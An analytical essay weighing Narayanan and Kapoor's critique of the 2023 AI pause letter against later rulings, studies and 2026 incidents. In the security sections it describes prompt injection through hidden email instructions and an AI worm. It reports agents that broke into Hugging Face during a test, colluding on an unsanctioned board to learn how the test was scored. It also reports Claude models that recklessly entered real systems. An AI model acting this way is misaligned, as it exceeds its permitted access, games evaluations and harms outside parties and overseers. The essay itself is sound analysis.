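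Courts have since taken up the complaint about uncredited work, with mixed results. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to American copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for the piracy. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but thought that unlicensed training would often be illegal because a model's output could swamp the market for the originals. Under the *Bartz* ruling, a company that buys one copy of each book can train on them and owe the authors nothing more, which leaves much of the original complaint unresolved.

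Early studies of employment found some harm but no mass unemployment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to others, with no such fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. These findings fit the post's picture of uneven damage better than the end of all jobs. However, both studies predate the agents of 2026, which can complete far more freelance projects unaided than those of 2025 could.

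### Loss of control or insecure software?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that science fiction had primed people to think of "terminators and killer robots". They wanted people to work on the danger of insecure software. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market. Once companies connected such models to email, files and other programs, attackers could use them to steal personal data, shut down systems or spread worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. They stressed that these attacks did not require a leap in capability, because existing models were vulnerable.

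The weakness comes from how language models take in text. The user's request and the material the model is working on arrive in a single stream, and the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions contained in that material. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, and an assistant asked to summarise the email may follow it, with access to everything its owner has let it open.

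Researchers soon showed that the warning was sound. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote an email that made AI assistants leak data and copy the malicious text into their replies, which infected the assistants that received them. They released it only in a test environment. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract a firm's internal data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

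In the most serious incidents of 2026, by contrast, no outsider had hijacked the AI. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment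 but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

These incidents support part of the post's warning. The danger came from connecting models to real systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected, and better network security would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. But they had described attackers exploiting weak models, whereas in these incidents capable models carried out the attacks. Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company is well beyond what GPT-4 could do, so the risk in that case did depend on a leap in capability.

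The incidents most directly support the letter's statement that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. They are much weaker evidence for the risk it raises of losing control of civilisation. Agents that break rules to find out how a test is scored are not seeking power over anyone, and people can partly guard against a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation. The break-ins do show that developers can temporarily lose control of an agent without any outside attacker, a possibility that was easy to dismiss as fiction in 2023.

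The 2026 agents are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that "risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", because they did their damage during tests. One could answer that giving an agent hacking tools and an internet connection is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. The principle would then hold, but safeguards that begin when a product goes on sale would begin too late.

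### Could anyone contain language models?

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection was to the letter's remedy. They thought it reflected a containment approach, which limits who can build or hold a technology, as governments do with nuclear weapons. But language models cost orders of magnitude less, their price was falling quickly, and the know-how was already widespread. Developers were also compressing models to run on ordinary devices. A four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air, and nobody could recall a file that small once people had copied it.

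Mowshowitz accepted much of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none of controlling LLaMA, so he thought training was by far the most promising place to intervene. Training a large new model, he reasoned, is slow and expensive and takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data. The institute likewise said that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The laptop example shows that governments cannot contain existing models, but the letter's proposed halt covered only models more powerful than any yet released.

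The post also argued that progress now came mainly from linking models together and connecting them to other software, rather than from making models bigger. This was partly right, because the agents of 2026 owe much of their usefulness to such connections. But a developer can use far more computing power to train a model without making it larger, and computing power, the institute's proposed measure for a pause, still matters a great deal. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

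This computing power is concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Limits on chips also seem to slow developers down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

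Containment of this kind does little more than delay a model's spread. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, were only some months behind the strongest public ones, so a capability that a government restricts this year may be free to download next year. A delay of months is useful only if people use the time, for example to fix software that a new model could attack. That was roughly the letter's argument for six months of work on shared safety rules, a much more modest aim than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

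OpenAI has since shown that a leading developer can stop. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This pause came with specific repairs, though Narayanan and Kapoor had called the pause button a feel-good measure. It was also far easier than the pause the letter requested, because a single company stopped for eleven days to deal with a problem in its own laboratory and didn't have to trust its competitors to stop too. Eleven days is too short to test the institute's belief in 2023 that the companies would like to pause but felt unable to do so alone.

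### Would product safety have been enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed product safety and consumer protection rules instead of a moratorium. The rules would depend on the use, so a medical application would face different tests from a search engine. This has a clear advantage over the letter's demand for confidence that a powerful system's effects would be positive, since a regulator can reasonably ask whether a diagnostic tool misses too many tumours. Mowshowitz favoured the letter but feared that its standard came close to a ban, because no developer could prove in advance that a general-purpose model would do more good than harm to society.

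The two programmes overlap, since the letter's signatories had also asked for liability, auditing and certification. Aguirre complained a year later that companies still faced almost no liability when people used their systems to cause harm, for example by making pornographic deepfakes. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to regulate only the uses of a model or its creation as well.

GPT-4's release shows the difficulty of relying on a single check. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested the model for dangerous abilities before release, but Mowshowitz noted that the final version was substantially more capable than the one tested. OpenAI then added plug-ins, which connect the model to other services, less than two weeks after the launch. A check during training would have missed the plug-ins, and so would a check on the finished chatbot unless somebody repeated it.

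Product law is also hard to apply to the break-ins of 2026, because Hugging Face was not a customer and the agents that attacked it were taking a test. A developer can still be held liable afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The threat of such a suit gives developers a reason to be careful during training, as long as the harm is small enough for a court to remedy.

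## Do capability hype and warnings of extinction share the same assumptions?

Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument combines three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others:

- People who promote AI and people who fear it both take developers' claims about its abilities at face value, and both assume that those abilities settle its effect on society.
- Alarm helps the companies, because it makes their products look powerful and justifies secrecy and rules that favour them.
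- Attention to existential risk draws attention or resources away from harms AI is already causing. This is the distraction claim.

In their reply to the pause letter, published at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter's treatment of GPT-4 an example of "criti-hype".

### Criti-hype

Criti-hype criticizes a technology while accepting and repeating its sellers' claims about how powerful it is. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* traces the idea to an essay by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating "Impossible AI", dates the term to 2021 and describes criti-hype as criticism that both depends on hype and adds to it. It depends on hype because the feared harm would happen only if the product worked as advertised, and it adds to hype by repeating the sellers'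 claims.

The paper's example is emotion AI, software sold as able to detect people's feelings. Early drafts of a European ban focused on mass emotional manipulation, until advocates redirected the law towards harms the software was actually causing. The word fits emotion AI well if the software can't do what its sellers promise. It is harder to apply to a language model that does much of what its developers claim and may or may not become dangerous.

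### Can a shared premise be true?

Showing that AI's promoters and its most frightened critics share a premise doesn't show that the premise is false. An oil company that boasts of its reserves and a climate scientist who fears the effects of burning them may rely on the same estimate, and their agreement isn't evidence for or against it.

The pause letter was open to the charge of criti-hype because it appealed to present abilities, citing two papers on GPT-4. The usual argument for existential risk concerns future systems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

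1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably find it useful to keep running, protect that goal and acquire resources.
3. Recursive self-improvement may quickly take it far beyond human abilities.
4. When people notice that it is not doing what they intended and try to correct it, it may resist, and by then it could outwit them.

Any of these steps may be wrong, but none depends on GPT-4 being good at law. Swoboda and colleagues also describe how people could cause extinction by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which doesn't require a machine with goals of its own.

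Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their account of what the two sides share. In 2023 they argued that both had an inflated view of current models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

In this newer version of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can stop a capable system from becoming a powerful one. Those who expect superintelligence doubt this, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what a system can access, monitor it, and give it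 important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capability alone doesn't determine AI's effect on society, because a new method must first become a usable product and then people must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. This argument is much better than the charge of hype, but it is a forecast about institutions, so it gives a reason to doubt the alarm without showing that everyone alarmed must be making the same mistake.

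In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues presented the argument as a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits. Many AI chief executives are in the top left because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities, are there too. People who see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect existing institutions from change are in the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the top right. For example, they agree with sceptics that clinical trials would delay an AI-designed drug, but they also ask how to make trials faster.

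The chart is unfair to some of the critics in the top left. A person can want to slow AI down because institutions adapt slowly. A government that takes five years to write safety rules delays useful products, but it also delays protection against dangerous ones. The pause letter's signatories wanted time to build regulators and safety standards, which makes little sense unless they took these delays seriously.

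### Are estimates of the risk more than guesses?

If the premise might be true, it would help to know how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can give a government a usable estimate. Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and the physics of impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases or theory, so any estimate rests on personal judgement.

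Those judgements vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the specialist forecasters gave answers close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates were too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Believing that a technology is that powerful can lead to hype, but it can also be a reasonable cause for worry.

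Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a forecaster's record on other questions could not show whom to trust, and offered a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, their scores under a standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, differ by roughly 0.01 on average, so the average gap over all questions is around 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck makes an average over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). Detecting a gap this small would therefore take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

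That figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly a hundred thousand questions would then be enough, and only about a thousand would involve rare events. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore expose a forecaster who overstates their probability. It still couldn't show that anyone is good at forecasting extinction, because extinction is unlike the other rare events.

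*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way of holding people accountable for their predictions about AI. A reader commenting below the 2024 essay makes a more awkward objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restricting AI development was "likely to increase x-risk" if nobody can estimate the risk. They had argued that those who want to limit people's freedom must justify their estimates. That is a reasonable rule about who has to make the case, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small or that restrictions would make it worse.

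### Does alarm help the companies?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so some of those giving the warning were also selling the technology. Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai.

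Lazar and his co-authors allowed that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely. But they argued that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could do the same damage much earlier, and that the greatest dangers from technology had come from people using it to gain wealth and power. They thought the industry leaders who had signed the statement on extinction risk were in the best position to do that, and that the rules those leaders proposed would strengthen their position. They compared the leaders to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

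According to the 2025 essay, fewer companies can compete if a government requires licences to build powerful models or bans open-weight ones. More products then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of those companies would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research.

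This gives a company a motive to exaggerate the danger, but its warning may still be right. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and others without a stake in the companies also signed. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm their products did, and that a company which frightens legislators may get more regulation than it wanted. One test of this was a 2024 California safety bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote. The governor vetoed it, partly because of the burden on the state's AI industry.

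AI companies also gain if governments treat AI as a normal technology and reject drastic restrictions on it, but that is no reason to think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. Likewise, the companies' gains from alarm are no reason to dismiss the extinction statement.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also presented the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should demand the elimination of such systems. If they thought the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could predict, existing harms should come first.

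The dilemma is a fair challenge to the executives, who kept building AI. But it leaves out a position that many worried people could hold, that the danger is some way off but preparing for it will take just as long. If a flood is expected in ten years and a dam takes ten years to build, work on the dam has to start now. Closing one company's data centres also achieves little if its competitors keep theirs open, though an executive who uses that excuse ought to support rules that bind everyone.

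### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023 that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from real risks, but they gave no measurements. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such worries draw the public's attention away from those risks. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

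Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

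Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones. In Study 1, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points.

In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The same people rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely, though that result was much weaker after correction. Study 3 had 4,800 participants and found no significant effect on either rating.

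So reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could call every one serious without giving anything up. The experiments also added stories about extinction without removing any others. An editor with room for one article on AI has to choose, as does a legislative committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant to award. A survey of the public cannot show how legislators would have spent their time, or funders their money, if fewer people had talked about extinction.

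Swoboda and colleagues looked at evidence closer to those decisions. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but their evidence is easy to check. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The California governor who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk signed several others on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues also cite search and funding data from late 2023 showing that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that foundations were still funding work on current harms. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

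Copyright was a possible exception in the search data. When interest in existential risk rose, interest in copyright tended to be somewhat lower than expected from general interest in AI. That estimate assumes that nothing else affected both, which is unlikely. International meetings were another exception, since the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 focused on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues thought this focus was natural for a summit on global problems, but conceded that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction.

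All this counts against the idea that present harms lost attention in 2023. It can't rule out that they would have gained more without the alarm, because ChatGPT was raising interest in AI generally at the same time. California's bill is hard to interpret for this purpose, because the catastrophic-risk camp lost when the bill was vetoed, but the legislature had still spent time on it. The distraction claim could still be true in this weaker form, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't supplied the evidence it needs.

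### What do Narayanan and Kapoor think now?

In a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said, "We're not AI skeptics." He described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and expected future jobs to be radically different. In October he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show in an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power*. According to the programme's description, he and Kapoor argue that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have "a road map".

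Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted slightly. In September 2025 they wrote that their account would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities, since many limits on its power lie outside the system. In the keynote, Narayanan said the account was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he was not "particularly losing sleep over it" and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, as their CRUX study did, to get early warning of such a discontinuity. This concession matters because self-improvement is the step in the argument for existential risk that would leave institutions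 the least time to react.

They still want governments to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from shocks, and regard making AI models themselves safe as only one defence among many. A practical weakness of this policy is that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another Knight Institute essay, acknowledges this reluctance, though it favours resilience over emergency powers.

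Some critics think "normal" is far too calm a word for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI may spread slowly but argues that the cause would be institutions, not AI itself. It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, arguing that this comparison credits every improvement in the machine to the person using it. Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and then championed human-computer chess teams, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had treated chess as a special case because speed matters unusually much in it. The reply points to protein structures and mathematical proofs, where AI has gone beyond what people had managed and speed was not the obstacle.

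These examples seriously weaken the idea that people are already near the limit of what is possible in most fields. They are less useful as evidence that a capable system will gain power, since a program that predicts protein structures controls nothing. The two sides also disagree about what kind of uncertainty the danger involves. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers first gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth and later ruled out. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it instead to nuclear war, where no amount of measurement will settle the risk in advance.

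Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk given that November, she agreed that "doomers" exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since in her view AI still doesn't work as advertised. She argued that calling AI normal presents it as the latest stage of progress that people must accept, when they could refuse it.

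Watters is wrong to suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI mundane, and they explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. She has a stronger case about progress. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself stand in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress", and gave resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Their chart measures how much AI could change society and what might slow it down. Neither axis covers whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI", a question Narayanan, Lazar and Howard asked in 2023.
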